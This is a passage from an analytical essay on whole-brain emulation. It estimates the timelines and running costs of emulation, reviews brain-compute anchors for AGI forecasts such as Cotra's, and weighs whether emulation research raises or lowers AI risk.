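| Learning how neurons change | Choosing experiments, improving simulations | Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature |
| Testing on mice | Analysing data, finding faults in the model | About two months per attempt, on an optimistic guess |
| Scanning a human brain | Tracing and proofreading | Weeks of chemical preparation, then months of imaging |
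| Building the equipment | Design and planning | Making parts and assembling thousands of microscopes |

The last row may be harder to achieve than it looks. A one-year scan would need about 16,000 of the fast microscopes, which do not yet exist, and a three-month scan would need about 64,000. Manufacturers worldwide currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes per year. djbinder thinks industry could expand production quickly because the instruments are simple, consisting mainly of a laser, a camera and a moving stage.

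The first row is the most uncertain, because nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need to learn how neurons change over hours and days. They could make these measurements by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, preserving them at a chosen moment and examining their molecules. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, but a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the scan.

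Simulating the molecules inside a synapse might replace some of these experiments, but at present it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. In one recent simulation, ten seconds of one signalling process in one tiny dendritic spine, where a synapse sits, took about 2,400 hours on a processor core. A very capable AI could not make a living neuron mature overnight, but it could invent more efficient simulations. If these became good enough, they might mostly eliminate the slowest biological step.

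Schons independently doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as the steps it speeds up most. He argues that emulation involves dozens of interdependent steps, and that chemistry and physics limit how fast many of them can go. This is a good argument against achieving an emulation in days or weeks, but a weaker one against achieving it in six months, because an AI could run many attempts in parallel and waste fewer of them.

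More radically, superintelligent AI might find a new way to scan a living brain. djbinder is sceptical because some physical signal would have to carry several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data out of the brain, and every known signal is too weak, too blurred or too damaging. But djbinder also admits to not having looked very hard for alternatives.

djbinder asks what would happen if AGI arrived tomorrow, but the estimate starts from a later point because it assumes a superintelligence that makes all the non-physical work almost free. An AGI that only matched human researchers would still make mistakes and spend time on analysis. If superintelligence took several years to follow AGI, the first emulation could also come several years after AGI.

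By djbinder's estimates, preparing in advance would not help much. If AGI were five years away, everything the field achieved before then would save about one month afterwards, and a $100 million investment would save about a third of a month. These estimates are guesses about how much work a later AI would have to redo.

Many of the detailed numbers come from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. djbinder developed the argument and edited the main text extensively, but used Claude for rough calculations and to write most of the appendices, which contain the estimates for laboratory work, experiments and computing. At least one appendix has a large error. It gives the width of a one-millimetre block of tissue expanded 16-fold as 16 centimetres instead of 1.6, and therefore plans for 25 to 30 cubic metres of gel when about 27 litres would be enough. This does not change the timetable, because laboratory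 space was not the limiting factor, but the other appendix figures also need checking.

### The hardware and cost of running an emulation

Once the emulation existed, someone would have to pay to run it. djbinder starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' published data, in which each of the 86 billion neurons has five compartments. Almost all the computation goes on the 170 trillion synapses. The program updates each one 10,000 times per second, using about eight operations each time:

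1.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

The neurons add only about 2 per cent. The total is the computing power needed to copy the brain's mechanisms in some detail, and it is roughly 14,000 times what Carlsmith estimates would be enough to match the brain's abilities. An Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, can do about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s on this kind of work, so the emulation would need about 209,000 of them.

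Most of those updates are unnecessary because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times per second on average. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, and calculates in one step how far its state has faded since the last spike. If neurons fire once per second, each synapse needs about 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000. The reduction for the whole brain is smaller, perhaps 10- to 50-fold, because the neurons still need constant updates and the chips must exchange spikes. djbinder also doubles the chips' speed by storing numbers less precisely, and doubles the computation to allow for long-term plasticity, which the original model lacks. The result is about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, or roughly 5,000 chips.

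But 5,000 chips could not hold the emulation in memory. The state of all the synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need around 40,000 chips. djbinder's central estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips, and the optimistic estimate is 10,000. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

The central estimate depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses to save memory, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still behave correctly afterwards. Without these deletions, the cost would be about $80,000 an hour. Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 chips, but that figure assumes the simplest type of neuron and uses the same team's data, so the match is not independent confirmation.

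An emulation will need fewer chips as the memory on each chip grows. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 7,000 could hold the central version of the emulation, although each costs more to rent.

It is harder to increase speed by spending more, because all the chips have to finish each step, a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they would have 20 microseconds per step, and the neurons' equations would take about 11 of those. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, too little even for the equations. djbinder therefore expects emulations to run at up to about five times human speed. Lu and colleagues' human-scale simulation ran far slower than a brain, even though its neurons were much simpler.

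At one to five times human speed, an hour of an emulated person's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. djbinder compares this with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The 20,000 chips needed to run the emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An emulation built soon after AGI would therefore be a poor way to do ordinary intellectual work.

These prices would not hold if emulation came much later. In 35 per cent of Sandberg's futures where emulation succeeded, neuroscience was the last requirement to be met, sometimes decades after computers had become powerful enough. The first emulation could then be cheap to run, and its owners could make many copies at once. Sandberg notes that the breakthrough might also come with little warning, because the field could seem stalled for years beforehand.

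## The brain's computing power as a yardstick for AI timelines

Since the 1980s, forecasters have used the brain's computing power to predict when AGI will arrive, a method that doesn't require emulating a brain. On the whole, they have predicted the growth of computing power much better than when it would produce human-level AI.

### Moravec's forecast from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec started from the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the nervous system. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement at one point in the image about ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 operations to compute each such signal, so a computer would need 10<sup>6</sup>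 × 10 × 100 = 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second to do the retina's job.

The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise between the two ratios, which gave 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second for the whole brain. A graph of past computer speeds suggested that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and Moravec expected human-level AI at about the same time.

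The hardware arrived earlier than predicted. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dates the milestone to 2008, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already passed it in 2002. Human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew what program to run. In 1999, Moravec moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method around 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Their dates look much more plausible today than Moravec's first one, although the method did not account for the computing power needed to train such a system.

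### Why function may need less computation than mechanism

Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, estimated the brain's computing power in four ways. One is to count the operations the brain's parts perform. The brain has up to about 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each passes on a spike about once per second, and each spike might count as one operation. With allowances for uncertainty, this gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, according to the summary in Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

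Carlsmith also used Moravec's method of scaling up from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina or part of the visual cortex. Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. Under the laws of physics, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. The remaining method uses the amount of information that neurons send one another as evidence of how much they compute. Carlsmith drew on all these methods to reach the central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent.

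An emulation needs far more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s because it has to reproduce the brain's mechanism. The model behind djbinder's running costs uses 80,000 FLOP/s per synapse. Carlsmith's count uses about one, because it leaves out everything that happens between spikes. Carlsmith assumes about six times as many synapses, but his total is still roughly 14,000 times smaller.

Whether that saving is real depends on what the computer is for. Someone emulating a brain has to track what happens between spikes, because nobody knows which of those events affect the brain's behaviour. A machine built to do a job doesn't have to copy the brain, just as a pocket calculator multiplies without modelling the neurons of a person doing mental arithmetic. Yudkowsky accepts that uploading a particular person might require simulating the flow of neurotransmitters, but finds it absurd that general intelligence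 would need every one of those flows.

### Cotra's six biological anchors

Moravec's forecast covered only the computation needed to run an AI system. Cotra estimated the far larger amount needed to train one with the methods of 2020.

Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and multiplied it by ten, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. The imagined model therefore performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations per "subjective second", the time in which it does about as much as a person does in a second. She then estimated how many parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, such a model would have. Networks in 2020 typically performed between one and 100 operations per parameter each time they processed an input, and a model working at human pace might process between 0.1 and ten inputs per second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter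 per second from these ranges, which implies 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

The training computation then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>0.8</sup>

*F* is the 10<sup>16</sup> operations per subjective second and *P* is the number of parameters. *KP*<sup>0.8</sup> is the number of training examples, about 10<sup>13</sup> for a model of this size. The constant *K* and the exponent come from experiments on how much more data larger networks need. *H* is the "effective horizon", the subjective time the model must work through to get one useful piece of feedback.

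The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that learns to write by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, but one learning how to master a new profession might need a year or more of experience before anyone could tell whether it was succeeding. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 10<sup>16</sup> × 32 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. Her own median is closer to 10<sup>31</sup> because she combined ranges of values instead of single numbers.

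She worked out three versions of the brain-sized network, each with a different horizon, and added three anchors based on other biological quantities. Each anchor's weight is her probability that the anchor describes the least computation needed.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
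| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
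| Evolution | All computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that even the computation of evolution would not be enough.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold because AI systems needed far more experience than people. AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes, and reading GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes. She also ruled out amounts that companies could already afford, which raised the median again, to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. She gave the anchor little weight because, if so little computation were enough, some company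 would probably have already built transformative AI or at least made a lot of money from trying.

The genome anchor rests on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than through all possible large brains. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Cotra tested the anchor against mice, whose genome is about the same size. If the genome determined the cost of training, about $2 million would have been enough in 2020 to train a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to pick up new video games as well as a person does. Several teams had tried to build models that learn new games quickly, but none had come close to that level.

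For the evolution anchor, Cotra took the time since the first neurons as 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was like a nematode worm, performing about 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP/s, and that 10<sup>21</sup> such animals were alive at any moment. Multiplying these gives 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, the figure in her report. Alexander gave the same figure in 2022 but 10<sup>45</sup> in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The larger number may come from a separate estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil, based on thermodynamics, which Ahuja and Schmidt list in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023). The difference would barely move the median date, because it affects only the tenth of the forecast that requires the most compute.

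### From computation to a date

To turn these amounts of computation into dates, Cotra projected how much computation a developer could buy and how much better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. Together, these rates imply that the computation available for a training run, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 2.5-fold per year after 2025.

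In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2031, a 50 per cent chance by 2052 and an almost 80 per cent chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and considered 2040 the earliest plausible median and 2080 the latest. She warned that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

The median seemed robust because it moved only to about 2065 when Alexander changed the weights, lowered the limit on spending and slowed both economic growth and the fall in prices. But Alexander also assumed faster progress in algorithms, which partly offset the other changes, and did not try a rate close to how fast algorithms have actually improved.

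### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected to basing AI timelines on the brain's computing power at all. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy completely differently from brains, and there is no reason to expect them to use computation the same way either. The energy comparison seems silly only because people know how brains and computers use energy. They don't know how brains turn computation into intelligence, or how the first AGI will, so assuming that the two are equivalent does not give a good estimate.

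On this view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power but have almost no information about how much AGI needs.

Yudkowsky was nevertheless confident that AGI could run on less computation than a brain. Most neurons fire fewer than 200 times per second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip could do in a long, fast sequence. A fast sequential machine can always imitate a parallel one by doing the parallel steps one after another, but many problems can't be split into parts that run in parallel. He also noted that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires for its computation. That is weaker support, since a brain could waste energy on moving ions around while running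 an efficient algorithm. Neither argument gives a date for AGI, because showing that a more efficient design is possible doesn't show when people will find it.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, had already read the anchors differently in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argued that if training an enormous network by brute force would eventually produce transformative AI, then by the time someone can afford to do that, someone will either have done it or have found a cheaper way. The anchors therefore give a rough latest date, and the possibility of a completely different design is a reason to expect AI sooner. This reading does not require AI to work like a brain.

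This answers the comparison with 20 watts, but the bound holds only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving at about the level of a GPT-4. That guess now looks wrong, since developers have scaled up similar networks by several thousand times and they have kept improving. The bound also depends on having enough data and testing, so Cotra treated her dates as a central estimate instead of an upper limit. Karnofsky's median at the time was about 2060, later than the date meant as a soft limit.

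Much of the disagreement was about algorithms. Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for training, whereas Yudkowsky expected new methods that would use computation in different ways. Chess gives some support to each side. Alexander reports a comparison by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who found that modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000. But the software of 1995 could not reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, so a single reduction factor describes progress well only at levels of play that the older method could reach.

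Yudkowsky also cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI 30 years in the future. Cotra's forecast of 2052 was 32 years away when she made it. The coincidence is a reason to suspect her forecast, but it isn't evidence about which of her assumptions was wrong.

Some forecasters rejected the method without offering an alternative. In a 2022 tournament, people with strong forecasting records estimated inputs such as the future price of computation. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's model gives about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with those estimates. When asked directly for the probability, the median forecaster gave 3.75 per cent.

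### The 2026 review of Cotra's forecast

By 2026, most people who expected current methods to lead to AGI put its arrival between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Alexander therefore asked what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast, since its other assumptions had held up well. Cotra had been right that scale would drive progress, and roughly right about prices and spending.

The review measures progress by effective computation, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It uses John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who published an updated version of the model in 2023, had expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The amount of computation in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold per year (the match with the forecast total is a coincidence), and algorithms became 3.0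 times as efficient each year.

The forecasters had expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, that error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap. Smaller errors in the same direction account for the rest. For example, the forecasters omitted longer training runs, to which Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

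The estimate for algorithms relied mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match the performance of an early network called AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers had been working directly on that narrow task and could measure their success easily. Later research suggested that progress is instead faster at the frontier, where methods have much more room for improvement than on an old and fairly easy task. A 3.0-fold annual gain halves the computation needed every seven or eight months, so even the study's unadjusted figure would have been far too slow.

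Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that the model also treated this progress as a fixed rate with no range of uncertainty. That helps explain why the model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many people now expect.

The timeline depends on how fast effective computation grows. If it has to increase by a factor of 10<sup>12</sup> and grows *g*-fold each year, the increase takes 12 / log<sub>10</sub> *g* years.

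- At 3.6-fold per year: 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years
- At 10.7-fold per year: 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years

Twelve orders of magnitude is slightly more than the gap between GPT-3's training compute (about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP) and the medium-horizon anchor. Starting from 2020, growth at the slower rate would cover twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, and growth at the faster rate by 2032. Cotra's forecast was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. At her post-2025 rate of about 2.5-fold per year, the same increase would take 31 years.

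Davidson brought the median forecast forward from 2053 to 2043 by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's numbers and got AGI in 2030. That date agrees with many current forecasts, which is encouraging for the method but doesn't confirm the anchors, because nobody can check how much computation AGI needs until someone builds it. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changed the result, since the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. He was unsure whether averaging the anchors had been a sound method or had just happened to work.

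Yudkowsky, who argued that AGI would probably arrive before 2050, was closer on timing. But he expected a new kind of AI to cause the acceleration, and Alexander judges that none has appeared. The largest change came in 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. This uses extra computation each time someone runs the model, and a forecast of training computation does not include it.

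### The anchors and the largest training runs

The forecast was almost exactly right about the size of the largest training runs in 2025. At the price Cotra projected for that year, a $1 billion run would have used about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The largest run known by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, and it used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI (2026) reports that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in all. This is faster than the 3.6-fold rate in the 2026 review. Combined with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, it would make effective computation grow about 15-fold per year. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would have passed that level by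 the start of 2027.

The anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so a fair comparison has to account for later improvements. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also puts the annual gain from better training techniques and data at about threefold. Over five years that compounds to a factor of about 243, so Grok 4's training was worth about 1.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2020 standards.

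| Anchor | Median FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4's actual computation | Multiple after adjusting for algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 20 | 0.08 |
| Short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20,000 | 80 |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 6 million | 25,000 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 60 million | 250,000 |
| Long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 200 billion | 800 million |
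| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 200 trillion | 800 billion |

After the adjustment, Grok 4's training computation was about twelve times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the model didn't cause change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. This counts against that anchor but doesn't rule it out, because the estimate had a long tail of higher values. If effective computation kept growing 10.7-fold per year from mid-2025, the largest run would reach the short-horizon anchor in about two years and the medium-horizon anchor in a little over five, around the end of 2030. However, developers can't keep lengthening their training runs, and Epoch AI expects that the end of this trend could slow the growth of training computation after 2027.

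The long-horizon anchor looks less plausible than it did in 2020. It assumes that a model must practise many year-long tasks before it can have a transformative effect. Developers have instead trained models mainly to predict the next word, with reinforcement learning on shorter tasks, and by 2026 these models could do work that takes a person hours. Skills learned on short tasks evidently transfer to longer ones to some extent, which Cotra had considered possible but uncertain.

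Training computation is also a rough guide to ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. The threefold credit in the table is an industry average and may be too high for Grok 4.

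No brain simulation seems to have changed any of these estimates. Carlsmith used synapse counts and firing rates from ordinary neuroscience, and the errors Alexander found all concern the AI industry. The simulations built so far cannot show how little computation a brain's abilities require, since none has those abilities. For instance, Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, simulated a mouse cortex at rest.

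A more accurate estimate of the brain's computing power would change AI timelines only modestly. In Cotra's formula, a model that needs ten times as much computation per second also has ten times as many parameters and needs more data, so training it takes about 60 times as much computation. At recent growth rates, developers make up that difference in less than two years. Even if AGI needed the full 14,000-fold increase from reproducing the brain's function to simulating its mechanism, it would arrive only about seven years later under the same formula, provided that growth continued.

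A working emulation of a small animal could still help. Modellers could simplify a faithful fly emulation step by step, removing ion channels, compartments and updates between spikes, until the virtual fly stopped behaving like a real one. This would show how much of the mechanism in that one brain the fly's abilities depend on.

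## Whether emulation research raises or lowers the risk from AI

Research towards emulation could affect the risk from AI even if nobody emulates a person before AGI arrives. It might give AI developers better algorithms, leaving less time for safety work. It might also show how brains produce social instincts such as compassion, or eventually lead to digital people who could handle the arrival of AGI more carefully than the rest of us. No experiment can settle these questions in advance, so the evidence is mostly strategic argument, with a few rough calculations.

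### The danger of partial success

Opponents of emulation research mostly accept that a faithful emulation of a decent person would be useful, but they worry about the decades before one exists. Emulating a person requires accurate models of how neurons fire, how synapses change, how gene activity alters a cell over hours and days, and much else. Researchers will probably develop these models one at a time, starting with the easiest. For most of that period, they would have some of the brain's mechanisms for intelligence running on a computer, but nothing that reliably thought or felt like a person. AI companies could take those mechanisms and use machine learning to fill in the rest.

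This would be easier than completing the emulation, because training a system to perform well is easier than making it human. Suppose a team has good models of how neurons fire but does not know how synapses change over days. It could substitute an artificial learning rule and adjust it until the network did well on tests. The result might behave like a person for half a minute, then become less like one as it learned by the artificial rule. It would have some of a person's abilities, but nothing would ensure that it had a person's values. A company could even do this without human data, by greatly enlarging a model of a mouse's cortex and training that.

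An emulation team could try to avoid this by leaving out learning, but the emulation would then form no new concepts or long-term memories and would be of little more use than a chatbot. The team could also work in secret, but it would have to prevent leaks from a large, multidisciplinary project for decades. If the opponents are right, emulation research does harm until it is almost finished, and most projects will never get that far.

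Salamon was more hopeful about emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, but acknowledged the same difficulty. Emulation depends mainly on hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also speeds up neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular person. Eth (2017) writes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous route to AGI. It would be harder to align with human values than AI designed from scratch because it would be messier, and it would lack the compassion that a faithful copy of a person should have.

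### Mapping the circuits behind motives

Byrnes agrees that a project to emulate a whole person would probably do harm, but supports mapping brains. His reasons depend on the division between the parts of the brain that learn and the parts that steer. A connectome of the cortex records what the animal has learned but reveals little about how it learns. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, whose circuits are fairly uniform, so Byrnes expects a complete map to add little that would help AI companies.

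Byrnes describes the hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

Byrnes cares most about which discoveries come first. If developers learned how the cortex learns before anyone understood social instincts, they could build brain-like AGI without knowing how to give it anything like compassion. Developers don't need to know where human motives come from to make AI more capable, so commercial competition is unlikely to produce that knowledge, and publishing it should do little to advance AI capabilities.

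Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, turn this idea into a five-year, $150 million proposal to the US Congress. It would fund connectomes of five brains from animals with contrasting social lives: a male and a female mouse, a monogamous prairie vole, a territorial tree shrew, and a naked mole-rat, which lives in cooperative colonies. Comparing them might reveal which reward circuits are associated with which social behaviours. The first complete mouse map is due after two years, which looks ambitious given that the largest published brain map is still a fly's. Payne heads E11 Bio, which develops the mapping technology, so the cost estimates do not come from a neutral party.

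The proposal also illustrates what opponents fear. A whole-brain map includes the cortex, and Marblestone and Payne promote possible "brain-inspired neuromorphic spin-offs" and a wiring template for energy-efficient chips as benefits to the United States. Opponents also doubt that research can be both this safe and this useful, because predicting how a superintelligent mind would act on a motive may require understanding how such minds work.

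How much the map would help with safety depends on how AGI is built. Byrnes expects language models to plateau and developers to turn to learning algorithms like the cortex's, which would need a designed set of innate drives. If AGI instead comes from systems trained mainly on human writing and feedback, developers would have no obvious way to build in a vole's bonding circuit. The map might still suggest better reward signals, but that is a weaker reason to spend $150 million.

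### What neuroscience has given machine learning

Past transfers from neuroscience to AI offer a partial test of the opponents' fear. djbinder's essay classifies 20 major innovations in machine learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. Only two drew on it heavily: the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional network of 1989, which recognises images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. Five had a weak connection and might well have come from engineering or mathematics alone. The other 13 had no connection. They include backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

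Ideas have also moved from AI to neuroscience. In 1988 the computer scientist Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the difference between successive predictions of reward. Nearly a decade later, neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons signal a similar difference.

djbinder used this record and research budgets to estimate how much a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI. The estimate is neuroscience's contribution to AI progress multiplied by the investment's share of a year's spending on relevant neuroscience.

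| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's contribution to AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Investment's share of relevant spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time by which AGI comes forward | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

In the central case, 3 per cent of 7 per cent of a year is 0.21 per cent of a year, or about a day. The high estimate of neuroscience's contribution corresponds to a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AGI forward by five years.

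An average loss of about a day can include a small chance of a much larger one. A 1 in 2,300 chance of losing five years, for example, also averages 0.8 days. The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience, although emulation projects directly target the mechanisms that AI companies might want. If the money were ten times as useful to AI, the central estimate would rise to eight days. A full emulation programme would also cost much more than $100 million. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI forward by about two and a half months.

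The historical record is therefore good evidence that modest spending now will make little difference, but weaker evidence about the later stages of a successful programme. Opponents can accept every entry in the list and reply that neuroscience has contributed little because neuroscientists do not yet understand enough of the brain to offer much that is useful. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, is betting that this will change and hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

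### A fully mapped microprocessor

Even a complete brain map might not reveal an algorithm that anyone could use. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers had already photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation tracked every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the games as "behaviours" and analysed the chip with standard neuroscience methods.

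They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Those transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that only one game happened to need.

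Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a particular brightness, although they did not directly control brightness. Averaging the activity in different regions produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation. A test of which regions influence one another identified some real connections and missed others. The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. It identified the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but did not reveal how the chip processes instructions.

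Jonas and Kording had complete wiring and recordings for a microprocessor and could run any experiment on it, but they still did not recover the kind of explanation that engineering students learn. A brain is harder to explain in most respects, since its cells vary and their behaviour is only partly known. The result counts against the idea that brain data will readily yield algorithms for AI companies to copy. It is not conclusive, because the simulations covered only the start-up of the games and Jonas and Kording deliberately applied the methods in a simple way. Better experiments, or AI systems analysing the data, might recover more.

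The study also gives some support to the opponents. The engineers' copy of the chip ran the games even though none of the analyses could explain how it worked. They could build it because they knew exactly what a transistor does. Modellers do not yet know exactly what a neuron does, but if they did, AI companies might be able to use a piece of simulated cortex as a component without understanding it, as long as it improved performance.

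### If emulated people came before AGI

The case for accepting some risk of speeding up AI is that emulated people might make AGI safer once it arrived. Salamon describes a country that is four years ahead of its rivals and can run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed. Its lead would amount to 4,000 years of thinking about safety. The country could also test emulated people repeatedly from the same saved state, and restore a researcher to a moment of peak productivity.

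The value of the four-year lead depends on how fast the emulations run. At djbinder's limit of about five times human speed, the lead would equal only 20 years of thinking at human speed. That would still be valuable, but rivals could plausibly catch up by other means, such as stealing the emulations.

The economist Robin Hanson has described in detail what might happen if emulations became cheap. According to the Foresight Institute's summary of his account at the 2023 workshop near Oxford, the age of emulations could begin within the next century and be established in less than a decade. Employers would copy the most productive people, so most emulations would descend from a few originals. Heavy competition would push wages down to the cost of the computers that emulations ran on. Emulations would work long hours but would not need to suffer hunger, pain or disease.

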